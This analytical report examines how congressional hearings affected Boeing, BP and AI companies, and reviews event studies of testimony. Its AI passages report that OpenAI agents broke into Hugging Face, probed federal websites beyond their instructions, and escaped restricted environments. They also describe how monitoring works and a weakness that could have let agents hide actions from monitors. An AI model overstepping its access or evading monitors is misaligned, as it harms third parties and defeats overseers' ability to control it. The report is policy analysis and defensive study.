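Calhoun testified on June 18, 2024, to the Senate investigations subcommittee that had heard Sam Salehpour's claims about the 787 two months earlier. He apologised to relatives of the crash victims and admitted that Boeing's culture was far from perfect and that managers had retaliated against employees who raised concerns. He said Boeing had disciplined people for retaliating, but he could not say how many it had fired.

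Calhoun's testimony was more candid than Muilenburg's, though most of it was already in the expert panel's report. Senator Josh Hawley asked him why he had not resigned. Calhoun had announced in March that he would leave by the end of the year, so the hearing did not cause his departure. Kelly Ortberg replaced him in August.

On the day of the hearing, the subcommittee's staff published new allegations from Sam Mohawk, a quality inspector at Renton, who said the factory had lost track of hundreds of defective parts and had hidden others from FAA inspectors. Boeing said it was reviewing the claims. As in the House inquiry, the material from inside the company was more useful than the chief executive's answers.

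### The FAA gives powers back

The FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). It then began to relax its controls. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks, a step the agency called limited delegation (FAA, 2025). That October, the agency raised the limit on MAX production from 38 a month to 42. At a hearing that April, Ortberg had promised not to speed up without "a stable production system" (Fortune, 2025).

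In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026). *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the agency had compared eight months of results from its own inspectors and Boeing's and found them similar. The comparison is better evidence than a company's description of its own culture. But Boeing's inspectors knew about it, and both groups were checking finished aircraft, where the cabin walls make it hard to see whether a door plug has its bolts.

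The FAA has kept some control. In November, Boeing still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). Boeing had also been trying to reach a steady rate of 47 MAX aircraft a month by September, and Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* attributes the delay to wing production.

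Legislators have also influenced the FAA through audits, but slowly. In November 2021, DeFazio, Larsen and their Republican counterparts asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to examine how the agency oversaw Boeing's factories. The audit was published in October 2024, nine months after the door plug blew out, and found weaknesses much like those the accident board later described. The FAA's deadlines for fixing them run to March 2028. The inspector general has since opened another audit, which Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) links to the blowout.

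### The drilling regulator and its rules

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the executive branch acted before the investigators did. On May 19, 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service, which he could do without a statute. One new body would lease the seabed, a second would enforce safety rules and a third would collect royalties. The National Commission did not exist yet, and the House committee did not send its letter on BP's well until almost four weeks later. The reorganisation took until October 2011.

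New drilling rules in October 2010 required two barriers in the final string of pipe, a pressure test of the well, and an engineer's certificate for the casing and cement. These requirements match several of the complaints in the House letter, but most of the requirements came from a safety report that Salazar had sent the President on May 27, before the letter. The overlap shows that the committee had chosen sensible subjects, but not that it caused the rules.

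A second rule that month required offshore operators to adopt safety management systems. The old agency had proposed a narrower version in 2009, and BP had objected, arguing that voluntary programmes were working well. Boeing gave the FAA much the same advice that year. After the blowout, the drilling regulator turned its proposal into a binding rule in six months, and companies had to comply by November 2011. In aviation, the 2027 deadline for a similar rule comes more than six years after Congress ordered the rule. The drilling regulator was faster partly because it already had a draft.

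The rules on well control have been less stable. In 2016 the Obama administration set stricter standards for blowout preventers and for monitoring wells. The Trump administration changed about a fifth of the provisions in 2019, dropping, for example, a requirement that government-approved outside organisations verify certain equipment. It said the changes removed unnecessary burdens without reducing safety. In 2023 the Biden administration tightened the rule again, requiring blowout preventers to be able to seal a well against the greatest flow engineers expected.

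### What Congress did about drilling

The House passed a broad drilling bill on July 30, 2010, by 209 votes to 193. It would have removed the $75 million limit on what a company owes for economic damage from a spill. The limit already did not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke safety rules. The Senate never voted on the bill, and only Congress could abolish the limit, so it remained. The Interior Department, which could adjust the limit for inflation, raised it to about $134 million in 2014.

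Congress passed the RESTORE Act in July 2012, but the law did not change how companies drill wells. It sends 80% of the civil water-pollution penalties from the spill to the Gulf states for environmental and economic recovery, as the National Commission had recommended. BP later agreed to pay $5.5 billion in such penalties, so $4.4 billion went to the Gulf.

The commission's former members tracked their recommendations through a group called Oil Spill Commission Action. In April 2012 they gave Congress a D, the industry a C+ and the administration a B. A year later they raised Congress to a D+, largely for the RESTORE Act. The grades measured how well each had followed the commission's own advice, so a poor grade is evidence of inaction but only weak evidence of how dangerous drilling was.

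### BP's reorganisation

On July 27, 2010, less than six weeks after Tony Hayward testified, BP announced that he would step down as chief executive and reported a quarterly loss of $17 billion. Hayward had told reporters he wanted his life back, and had gone to a yacht race while the well was still leaking. His evasive testimony can only have added to a strong case for replacing him.

His successor, Bob Dudley, set up a safety and operational risk division that autumn. It placed its own specialists in BP's businesses and could stop work. This was a break with Hayward, who had argued at a 2007 meeting that layers of checking can increase risk. The House committee had published the notes of that meeting, but the division more likely came out of BP's own investigation of the blowout, which was finished three weeks before Dudley announced the change. For the last quarter of 2010, BP also based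 employees' performance bonuses entirely on safety.

In July 2011 BP adopted standards for its Gulf wells that went beyond the law. Its seabed blowout preventers would have two sets of blades that could cut the drill pipe and seal the well, one more than the rules required. BP's engineers or an outside expert would also carry out or witness laboratory tests of the cement. The cement testing addresses the commission's discovery about Halliburton's cement more directly than it addresses anything in the House letter. But BP also needed to persuade the regulator to let it drill in the Gulf again.

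Prosecutors later required BP, as part of its guilty plea, to accept an outside safety monitor and an outside ethics monitor for four years. The Environmental Protection Agency also barred it from new federal contracts from November 2012 to March 2014, which kept it from winning new leases in the Gulf. By BP's own count, its most serious leaks and other failures of containment fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. Some of that drop probably reflects better safety, but BP was also selling refineries and oilfields to pay for the spill, so it had fewer sites where accidents could happen.

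BP's competitors made one change that closely followed a hearing. Five weeks after Rex Tillerson told the House that the industry was not well equipped for a large spill, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced a $1 billion system for capping and containing leaks in deep water. Tillerson's admission may have made it harder for them to do nothing. But they had also seen BP failing to stop its leak, and they wanted the government to lift its halt on deepwater drilling.

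### Whether drilling became safer

When the safety bureau tightened the well-control rule in 2016, it reported eight losses of well control in 2013 and seven in 2014, about the same rate as before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In one of them, in July 2013, a natural gas well in shallow water blew out. All 44 workers escaped before the rig caught fire.

These figures are evidence that the first round of reforms did not quickly make blowouts rarer, but they are weak evidence about the risk of another Macondo. With only seven or eight cases a year, a change of a few may be chance, and the count also depends on how many wells companies drill. A minor loss of control that the crew fixes in an hour counts the same as a fire. Better equipment might make blowouts less deadly without reducing the count. Disasters on the scale of Macondo are so rare that even a decade without one would be little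 evidence that the risk had fallen.

### What needed Congress

Regulators forced the fastest changes, using powers they already had. Boeing could not deliver a MAX to an American airline during the grounding, and oil companies could not drill new deepwater wells until the halt ended. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, and by 2018 BP put its total bill for the spill at about $65 billion. A company losing that much would have replaced its chief executive and promised a new approach to safety even if no committee had questioned anyone.

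Only Congress could make the changes that required changing the law. The FAA could not repeal the 2018 provisions on delegation, and neither Boeing nor the FAA could give factory workers a new legal claim against retaliation. The Interior Department could not redirect pollution penalties to the Gulf. The companies could create safety committees, reporting channels and stricter drilling standards on their own, but they can also abolish them.

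If hearings matter only when law follows, changes should be larger and last longer where Congress legislated. The evidence is stronger that they lasted longer than that they were larger. The drilling rules shifted with each change of president, while the aviation law's duty to disclose and its limits on delegation have stayed in force. But the aviation law did little to change the work of mechanics in Renton, and the FAA's limit on production did more.

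Congress has also loosened part of the aviation law. The 2020 act barred the FAA, after two years, from approving new airliner designs that lacked a central system to help pilots sort out warnings. Boeing's MAX 7 and MAX 10 lacked one and were going to miss the deadline. In December 2022 Congress exempted them, on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet, including a better check on the angle sensors. Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if all MAX versions had similar cockpits, while relatives of the crash victims opposed the exemption. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the FAA approved the MAX 7 in August 2026 after years of extra testing and design changes.

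## What changed at AI companies after congressional pressure

No U.S. regulator can stop AI developers' work the way the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. But developers also face pressure from reporters, lawsuits, state laws and their own employees, so a change that follows a senator's letter may have another cause, and some changes came before the letter.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The news site Vox revealed the terms on May 17. Sam Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to the shares, and that OpenAI was already changing its paperwork. Within about a week, OpenAI wrote to former employees, releasing them from the promise unless it had also promised not to criticise them.

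The senators wrote after workers and whistleblowers had already raised concerns. In June, current and former OpenAI workers published an open letter asking AI companies to let employees raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. On July 22, five senators led by Brian Schatz asked Altman how OpenAI was meeting its public safety commitments, Whistleblower Network News reported. Chuck Grassley sent his letter at the start of August.

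The senators therefore cannot have caused the release. Press coverage was the immediate cause, and OpenAI also had to keep the trust of researchers its rivals were eager to hire. According to Press Herald, Grassley's letter itself cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4 Omni model to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

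The letters may have had some effect on government testing. The five senators also asked whether OpenAI would let federal agencies test its next major model before release. On August 1, Altman said that OpenAI was working on such an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute, and the institute announced it four weeks later. The senators had written only to OpenAI, but Anthropic signed a similar agreement at the same time. The institute was probably negotiating with both companies already, and the letter at most gave Altman a reason to mention the talks.

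### Teenagers and chatbots in 2025

The sequence is more tangled for chatbots and teenagers, because several kinds of pressure arrived within ten weeks.

| Date in 2025 | Outside pressure | Company response |
|---|---|---|
| August 14–15 | Reuters reveals Meta rules that let its chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children, and Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | Meta says it has removed the passages |
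| August 26 | The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sue OpenAI | OpenAI says it will introduce parental controls |
| August 29 | | Meta says it is training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers |
| September 2 | | OpenAI promises the controls within a month |
| September 11 | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to explain how they protect children | |
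| September 16 | Bereaved parents testify to the Senate | OpenAI announces a plan to estimate users' ages |
| September 18 | Hawley demands documents from OpenAI | |
| September 29 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 13 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots | |
| October 17 | | Meta announces parental controls for its AI characters, to follow in 2026 |
| October 28 | Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors | |
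| October 29 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25 |

Hawley chaired the September hearing. Matthew Raine, whose family had sued OpenAI, testified about his son Adam, who had died by suicide. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had also died by suicide, testified about Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Two days later, Hawley gave Altman an October deadline to hand over documents about the risks to young users, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025).

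OpenAI promised parental controls three weeks before the hearing, on the day the Raines sued. It said recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis weighed heavily on it, and admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The lawsuit explains the controls better than anything the Senate did. The hearing probably affected the timing of the age-estimation plan, since OpenAI published it hours before the parents testified. OpenAI began rolling out the system to ordinary users four months later.

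Meta removed the passages on romantic role-play after Reuters asked about them, before Hawley opened his inquiry. The retraining came two weeks after the inquiry began and may have been partly a response to it, but 44 state attorneys general had also written to AI companies about children's safety that week. In January 2026, days before a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its apps, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

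Character.AI's ban on minors is the change that Congress is most likely to have influenced. The company lost young users as a result, and the ban went beyond California's new law, which required only measures such as reminders that the user is talking to a machine. The Senate bill would have required a ban, and the company announced its own the day after the bill was introduced. It is unlikely to have planned such a change overnight, but it may have known that the bill was coming. The company itself cited news reports and questions from regulators. Families had also been suing it since 2024, and more sued on the day of the hearing. Congress probably added to the pressure but was not the main source.

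In one later letter, legislators were behind events. On September 30, Hawley and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, chair of the Senate's health and education committee, sent OpenAI six questions (Senate HELP Committee, 2025). They asked whether ChatGPT had any age-verification tools, although OpenAI had described its plan to estimate ages two weeks earlier and had launched parental controls the day before. The letter's evidence about harm came from press reports, including coverage of the lawsuits.

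The senators' fourth question was much better because it asked whether OpenAI had procedures to identify and track "adverse events", a medical term for harm that follows a treatment. Comparing the number of such events before and after the new controls would be the most direct way to tell whether the controls work, but only OpenAI has the data.

### Whether the teenage controls work

OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link an account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and switch off features such as voice and image generation. OpenAI can also alert the parent if it detects signs that the teenager may be in danger. But the teenager has to accept the link, and can avoid it by using a different account.

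Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, tested the controls within days of the launch and got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. His test is strong evidence of a loophole, but it doesn't show how many teenagers use it. Many would not bother, and a small obstacle may stop a teenager in distress late at night. The controls also do nothing for children whose parents don't set them up, and those may include many of the children most at risk.

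Estimating ages automatically avoids this dependence on parents. OpenAI's system estimates age from how people use their accounts and applies the teenage settings to anyone it classifies as under 18. It will misclassify some adults as children and some children as adults. The adults can prove their age, but the children have no reason to complain, so complaints will understate how many children the system misses. To judge how well it works, outsiders would need its error rate for users whose ages are known.

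Character.AI's ban is stricter because it is meant to keep teenagers from opening chats at all. It still depends on detecting teenagers, and some of those it turns away will find another chatbot, perhaps one that has drawn no attention from Congress. A fall in harmful conversations on Character.AI would therefore overstate the ban's benefit.

### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI halted work several times after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and people publicly discussing "the pause" often confuse these halts with one another. Most of them involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for successful attempts.

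| Start | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the other work case by case |
| July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| By August 18 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 26 |
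| September | Training of its most capable models | Resumed on October 1 |

Some development continued even when the summer halt was at its widest. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that it was continuing smaller training runs and evaluations to check its safeguards. Some work on its next model, Astra, was also continuing in more secure environments, while a "significant number" of Astra runs were on hold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public 16 days later.

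OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. It did not mention Congress. Fortune (2026) reports that the company told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent.

The dates support OpenAI's account, at least regarding Congress. The first restrictions came immediately after the breach. The first congressional letter was dated July 31 and announced by its senders on August 3 (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Greg Casar's 23 questions came a week after that. Executives could have expected letters from the day they admitted responsibility, but they had reason enough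 to stop agents that had just taken over part of the company's own network. OpenAI also had to consider the European Commission, which had a power that no member of Congress who wrote to the company could match. Since August 2, the Commission had been able to order a general-purpose model off the European market, as The Next Web (2026) notes.

#### The September pause

Congress may have had more influence on the second pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause on Friday, September 25, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. Its agents had searched federal websites and gone beyond their instructions. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another they took public material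 from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to pause again.

Three members of Congress had already sent critical letters that month, and Hawley's hearing was five days away, so OpenAI had reason to look careful. But Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September, only weeks after OpenAI had described its tighter controls. Altman had also publicly called for AI development to slow down, so continuing after another escape would have been awkward even without a hearing. The incident is the more likely cause of the pause, and the approaching hearing may have affected how quickly OpenAI announced it.

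OpenAI resumed training on October 1, the day after the hearing, but did not announce it until October 23. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Reuters reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed, and that the company barred internet access when training restarted. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose maintainers then released corrected versions, so the pause also benefited other organisations.

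In their October 29 letter about the fired researchers, Casar and his colleagues also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on training, testing and tool use in place until independent oversight existed, Constantin reports. Training had already resumed four weeks earlier. Some restrictions on testing or tools may have remained, so part of the request may still have applied, but its central demand was out of date. A company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume, and legislators without access to its records may not learn of the decision until well afterward.

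### The new monitors

The change in monitoring could matter more than either pause because it is meant to last. OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs and most use of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the breach. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it requires monitoring of all tool use inside the company.

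The system first uses simple detectors to check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated reviewers, which examine what the model did and any reasoning it wrote. For the most serious alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff, who must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

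The rule about pausing may be the most valuable part, because OpenAI's staff had noticed trouble in late May and let the evaluations continue. A better detector would not have helped much if staff could still continue after an alert. OpenAI says it has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The evidence that the monitors would have caught the breach comes from OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said on August 26 that the company's current system would have paged staff "more than a day" before the agents broke in. That fits the margin of more than 30 hours in the October replay, but both figures were produced with hindsight. The August report says OpenAI used lessons from its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting the kinds of behaviour involved.

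The monitoring system's success on the July models may also not carry over to newer ones. Part of the system reads a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI has called Astra "less monitorable". Simulated attacks that the monitors' designers have not seen are a better test. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks, audits of current activity and attempts to defeat the monitors among OpenAI's methods, but OpenAI is still doing the checking itself.

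METR and Redwood Research provide the nearest thing to an outside check. On October 22 they said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but Reuters reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The review may have looked at an older version of the system, so it doesn't refute the 30-hour claim, but it does show that outsiders with access can find gaps that a replay of one old incident would miss.

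Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed the pauses either. Inventing one would be very risky for OpenAI because hundreds of employees would know, but it would be harder for them to expose a real pause that was narrower than it sounded.

### Changing what legislators can see

Sceptics argue that companies fix what legislators can see and leave the rest alone. All three episodes offer some support for this view. A contract clause, a parental settings page and a training pause are easier to describe in a letter to Congress than the error rate of an age-estimation system or the number of alerts that managers overrule. In a letter to Casar and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, on September 2, OpenAI said it was building automated shutdown for its AI systems. The Next Web points out that the company had already described this work in public, so the letter promised the two legislators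 something that anyone could have read about the week before.

OpenAI's exit agreements no longer include a promise not to criticise the company, but in 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over their outside contacts. If the researchers are right about why they were fired, removing the promise did not make it safe for employees to speak to outsiders.

But visibility is a poor measure of a change's usefulness. Releasing former employees from the promise let them describe the company's failings without risking a lawsuit. Character.AI's ban is highly visible, and it keeps some children out of harmful conversations even if others get round it. Users also need to see a parental control to use it.

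A public commitment can also help a later investigator. A committee with a subpoena could ask for the records of every serious alert and check whether staff had followed the 30-minute rule. Before August 2026, it would have had no stated standard to compare them with.

The sceptics' argument is strongest where a company adopts a visible measure in place of a more effective one, for example if it pauses for a week instead of setting up monitoring that works, or adds parental controls instead of making its chatbot respond safely to a suicidal teenager. There is little sign that OpenAI substituted a pause for monitoring, because it did both. The added cost of monitoring also recurs on every run it covers, which suggests that the monitoring was not just for appearances, though the 20% estimate of that cost is the company's own.

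### Federal legislation in late 2026

Congress has passed laws on particular harms from AI, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models. No federal statute requires OpenAI to monitor its agents, pause after an escape or let an outsider check its fixes, so the company could drop these measures. California's laws on frontier AI and companion chatbots are binding, but they cover only some of the same issues.

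The most promising negotiations in the autumn were between Republicans and Democrats in the Senate Commerce Committee. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported on September 14 that the talks could advance that week. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks. Anthropic, some Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they thought the result might let the industry police itself.

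The talks have not produced a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans held 53 seats, so a compromise that Democrats regarded as self-policing would struggle to pass. Republican leaders were not pushing for anything stronger. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies, and President Trump told reporters later that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The heads of the leading companies had just called for regulation, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

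OpenAI may support the talks because it wants a common standard that also binds its rivals, since monitoring is expensive and a competitor could save money by skipping it. It may also prefer a mild law now to a strict one later. The sceptics' objection fits the second motive better, but both could be present, and the text of a bill would be better evidence than the company's enthusiasm. The most important question is whether somebody outside the company can demand records and stop a release.

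Since the November elections, Democrats have had less reason to accept a weak compromise, because from January their own chairs will decide which bills the committees take up. They will still need Republican votes in the Senate to pass most bills, and Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

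## Statistical studies of congressional testimony and company behaviour

Boeing and BP each had so many problems at once that it is hard to isolate the effect of a hearing on either company. Researchers can partly reduce this problem by studying hundreds of hearings together, since unrelated good news at one company tends to offset bad news at another. But this requires a measure available for every company, and researchers have mostly used share prices and advertising, which are poor indicators of how a company treats an engineer's warning.

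### How an event study works

An event study measures how investors react to news. The researcher estimates the return a share would normally have earned, usually from how closely it followed the market in earlier months, and subtracts this estimate from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return, which *Investor Reaction to Financial Disclosures Across Topics* (2018) attributes to new information reaching the market.

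The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and its chief executive testifies on a Tuesday.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.20% | +0.24% | −0.40% | −0.64% |
| Tuesday | +0.50% | +0.60% | −0.90% | −1.50% |
| Wednesday | −0.30% | −0.36% | +1.00% | +1.36% |

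If the company is worth $100 billion, Tuesday's abnormal loss is $1.5 billion. Over all three days, the abnormal returns total only −0.78%, so the choice of days can roughly halve the estimated loss.

Event studies work best when investors did not expect the news and nothing else important happened at the same time. BP agreed to a $20 billion claims fund the day before Tony Hayward testified, so its share price that week does not show what investors thought of his answers. *Event Studies*, a guide to the method, treats an abnormal return as a description of the price movement, which does not by itself establish a cause.

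Facebook's shares rose 4.5% on April 10, 2018, the day Mark Zuckerberg first testified to the Senate, adding $21.3 billion to the company's value. Investors thought he had handled the questions better than expected, according to *Here's Why Facebook Just Gained $21 Billion in Value* (Shen, Fortune, 2018). But the Nasdaq index also rose 2% that day as fears of a trade war with China eased (Shen, 2018). If Facebook normally moved in line with the index, only about 2.5 points of its gain were abnormal. Investors were relieved partly because the senators had questioned him badly, which was no reason to expect Facebook to handle personal data more carefully.

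### Two studies of share prices with opposite results

Ridge, Ingram and colleagues (2019), in *Market reactions to non-market strategy*, found that companies earned positive abnormal returns around their testimony to Congress. They analysed 622 testimonies by representatives of Fortune 500 companies between 2004 and 2014, according to the University of Arkansas' *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony* (2019). They argue that investors treat testimony as a sign of political influence, because access to a committee is valuable and hard to get. In support, they found larger gains when the witness was more senior, the testimony was longer, or the committee had authority over the company's industry.

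More surprisingly, the benefit of sending a senior witness was greater when legislators were hostile. The researchers suggest this is partly because hostile hearings attract extra attention, so investors look more closely and are reassured that the company will survive. This explanation does not fit well with their finding that media coverage made no significant difference.

Investors' relief after an uneventful hearing could explain the gains about as well as the value they place on influence. If investors value influence, a company's shares should rise when they learn that it will testify, whereas relief implies that the shares fall on that news and recover after the hearing. Returns around the testimony alone cannot separate the two explanations.

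*A source of new information?*, a University of Texas thesis, found the opposite effect. Its author started with 3,300 witnesses at hearings on business regulation between 2000 and 2005, and identified 99 listed companies that had testified at 117 of the hearings. Their shares fell on average, and fell further if the company was politically sensitive or the hearing was in the Senate. Among companies that met all the conditions associated with larger falls, the drop was 1.6%, which the author treats as an upper bound.

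That drop equals half a standard deviation of the shares' daily returns, so one standard deviation was about 3.2%. Even the largest estimated effect was therefore smaller than the price changes on many ordinary trading days. Researchers can detect it by averaging across many companies, but a board looking at its own share price might not notice it and would have little reason to change how the company works.

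The different periods may explain some of the conflict. The thesis covers the Enron and WorldCom scandals and the 2002 accounting law that followed, when investors had good reason to see a hearing as a threat. But Ridge and colleagues' sample also includes a crisis, the 2007–2008 financial crash. In the years after it, the House Financial Services Committee held more hearings, with more witnesses at each, according to *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of congressional hearings. If a political crisis were enough to make testimony harmful, those years should have lowered the sample's average.

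The type of hearing is a better explanation. The thesis covered only hearings on business regulation, where Congress was more likely to impose costs. Ridge and colleagues' sample of large companies' testimony probably includes many appearances in which a company promoted its own views or helped a friendly legislator.

The two studies' results also differ on which companies gain or lose most. Ridge and colleagues found that high regulatory risk strengthened the gains from a senior witness and long testimony, whereas in the thesis, the largest falls were among politically sensitive companies. The choice of companies may matter, because Ridge and colleagues studied Fortune 500 firms, which can afford experienced lobbyists and long preparation, while the thesis sample was open to any listed company. Researchers would need to analyse both samples with the same method, and separate friendly invitations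 from investigations, to resolve the difference.

What legislators say about a company may also matter more than its appearance at a hearing. *Using Social Media to Identify the Effects of Congressional Viewpoints* (Bianchi, Gomez Cram and Kung, 2021) found that share prices rise after members of Congress tweet in support of a company and fall after critical tweets, with most of the effect coming from tweets about policy. A hearing can contain several hours of both support and criticism, so the average effect could easily be positive in one sample and negative in another.

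*CoCoHD* (2024), another hearing dataset, includes an analysis of energy shares, which found that legislators' stance in major energy hearings was correlated with returns about a week later, and that share prices became less volatile for up to a month. The paper suggests that the discussions made the market's outlook clearer. But the analysis used hearings held when volatility was already above its median, and unusually high volatility tends to fall anyway.

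### Advertising after repeated hearings

In *Political Costs and Strategic Corporate Communication*, Cuny, Kim and Mehta (2022) studied how companies advertise after testifying to Congress. They suspected that companies facing a threat from Congress would direct advertising at the voters who elect the legislators responsible.

One study combined a media consultancy's estimates of advertising by 99 industries in 3,101 American counties from 2015 to 2019 with the transcripts of 6,230 congressional hearings from 2014 to 2018. Fortune 1000 companies testified at 356 of the hearings, about 6%. The researchers counted an industry as under threat if its companies had testified at three or more hearings in a year, and then looked at advertising the following year.

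Advertising rose by 8.6% in counties represented by members of the committees that had held the hearings, and by 3.7% in other counties. This is a good comparison because companies that only wanted more customers would have little reason to favour committee members' voters. The result held when the researchers removed electorates whose legislators seemed likely to have chosen committees that oversee their local industries, a choice that could produce the same pattern.

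The paper's main result is that advertising increased 132% more in committee members' counties, a gap of 4.9 percentage points. The researchers put this gap at $59,079 per industry in each county, based on average spending of $1.2 million. Based on median spending of $64,000, it would be about $3,100. The estimates cover whole industries, so some of the extra advertising may have come from companies that never testified.

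The increase in advertising was larger in election years, after hostile hearings, and when a chief executive had testified, which fits the idea that companies were responding to political danger. Cuny and colleagues did not test whether the advertising worked, or whether the companies also fixed whatever had worried Congress. They mention Facebook's campaign of 2018, the year Zuckerberg testified, which promised that "From now on, Facebook will do more to keep you safe," but a company could make that promise whether or not it had changed anything.

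Huang (2023), in *The Politics of CSR Activity*, found a similar preference for inexpensive gestures. Huang examined press releases about environmental and social work from 7,478 listed American companies between 2004 and 2017. Companies issued more of them when a senator from their home state chaired the Senate's environment or health committee. The additional releases mostly described less costly activities, and often things the company had already done. In the three months after a home-state senator left a relevant committee for reasons such as death or a government appointment, companies became 12.2% less likely to issue such releases. Huang studied how companies court friendly senators, so the results are weak evidence of how companies respond to hostile questioning. They still give reason not to treat a company's announcements after a hearing as evidence of reform.

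### Friendly invitations and investigations

Cuny and colleagues also compared companies from industries that appeared at one or two hearings in a year with companies from industries that appeared at three or more. The first group had given more money to the committee chair and was more likely to have large operations in the chair's state, so some of their invitations were probably favours. At the second group's hearings, legislators talked more about legislation, and the companies' share prices had been more volatile beforehand. Only 7.3% of the yearly industry records showed three or more hearings.

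Boeing was among the four companies that testified most often in those transcripts, with at least ten appearances between 2014 and 2018. Those appearances did not reveal the problems with MCAS.

When Congress invites an executive to discuss policy, as it has with most AI executives since 2023, the company usually has something to gain and can prepare a case for the law it wants. After a disaster, an executive has to defend the company. Its shares have usually fallen already, so a competent performance may raise them even if the hearing reveals serious failures. An average that includes hundreds of routine appearances is therefore a poor guide to what happened after Hayward or Dennis Muilenburg testified.

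The information that witnesses bring also varies. Ban and colleagues measured it in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 by counting words associated with analysis. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and representatives of religious groups used the lowest. The gap between federal officials and private citizens was only about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923 words.

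Counting words is a rough way to measure information, and it misses the facts that matter most in an investigation. A witness can speak analytically for an hour without mentioning an alarming test. One sentence is enough to disclose the Boeing test pilot's slow response to MCAS, for example. The study is mainly about hearings held to make policy, where its measure is more useful.

They also found that Congress now hears from about a fifth as many witnesses as it did in the late 1970s, and that it may have become worse at finding experts. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on new technologies. The committees that had relied most on Congress's own experts then invited far fewer scientific and technical witnesses, perhaps because staff need some expertise to know whom to ask. Committees without that expertise are at a serious disadvantage when they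 investigate flight-control software or an AI training run.

### What share prices and advertising miss

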